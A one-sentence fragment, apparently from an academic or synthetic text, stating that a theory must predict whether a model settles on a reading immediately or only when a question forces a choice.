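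For scope, the theory must also predict whether a model settles on a reading at once or only when a question forces a choice.
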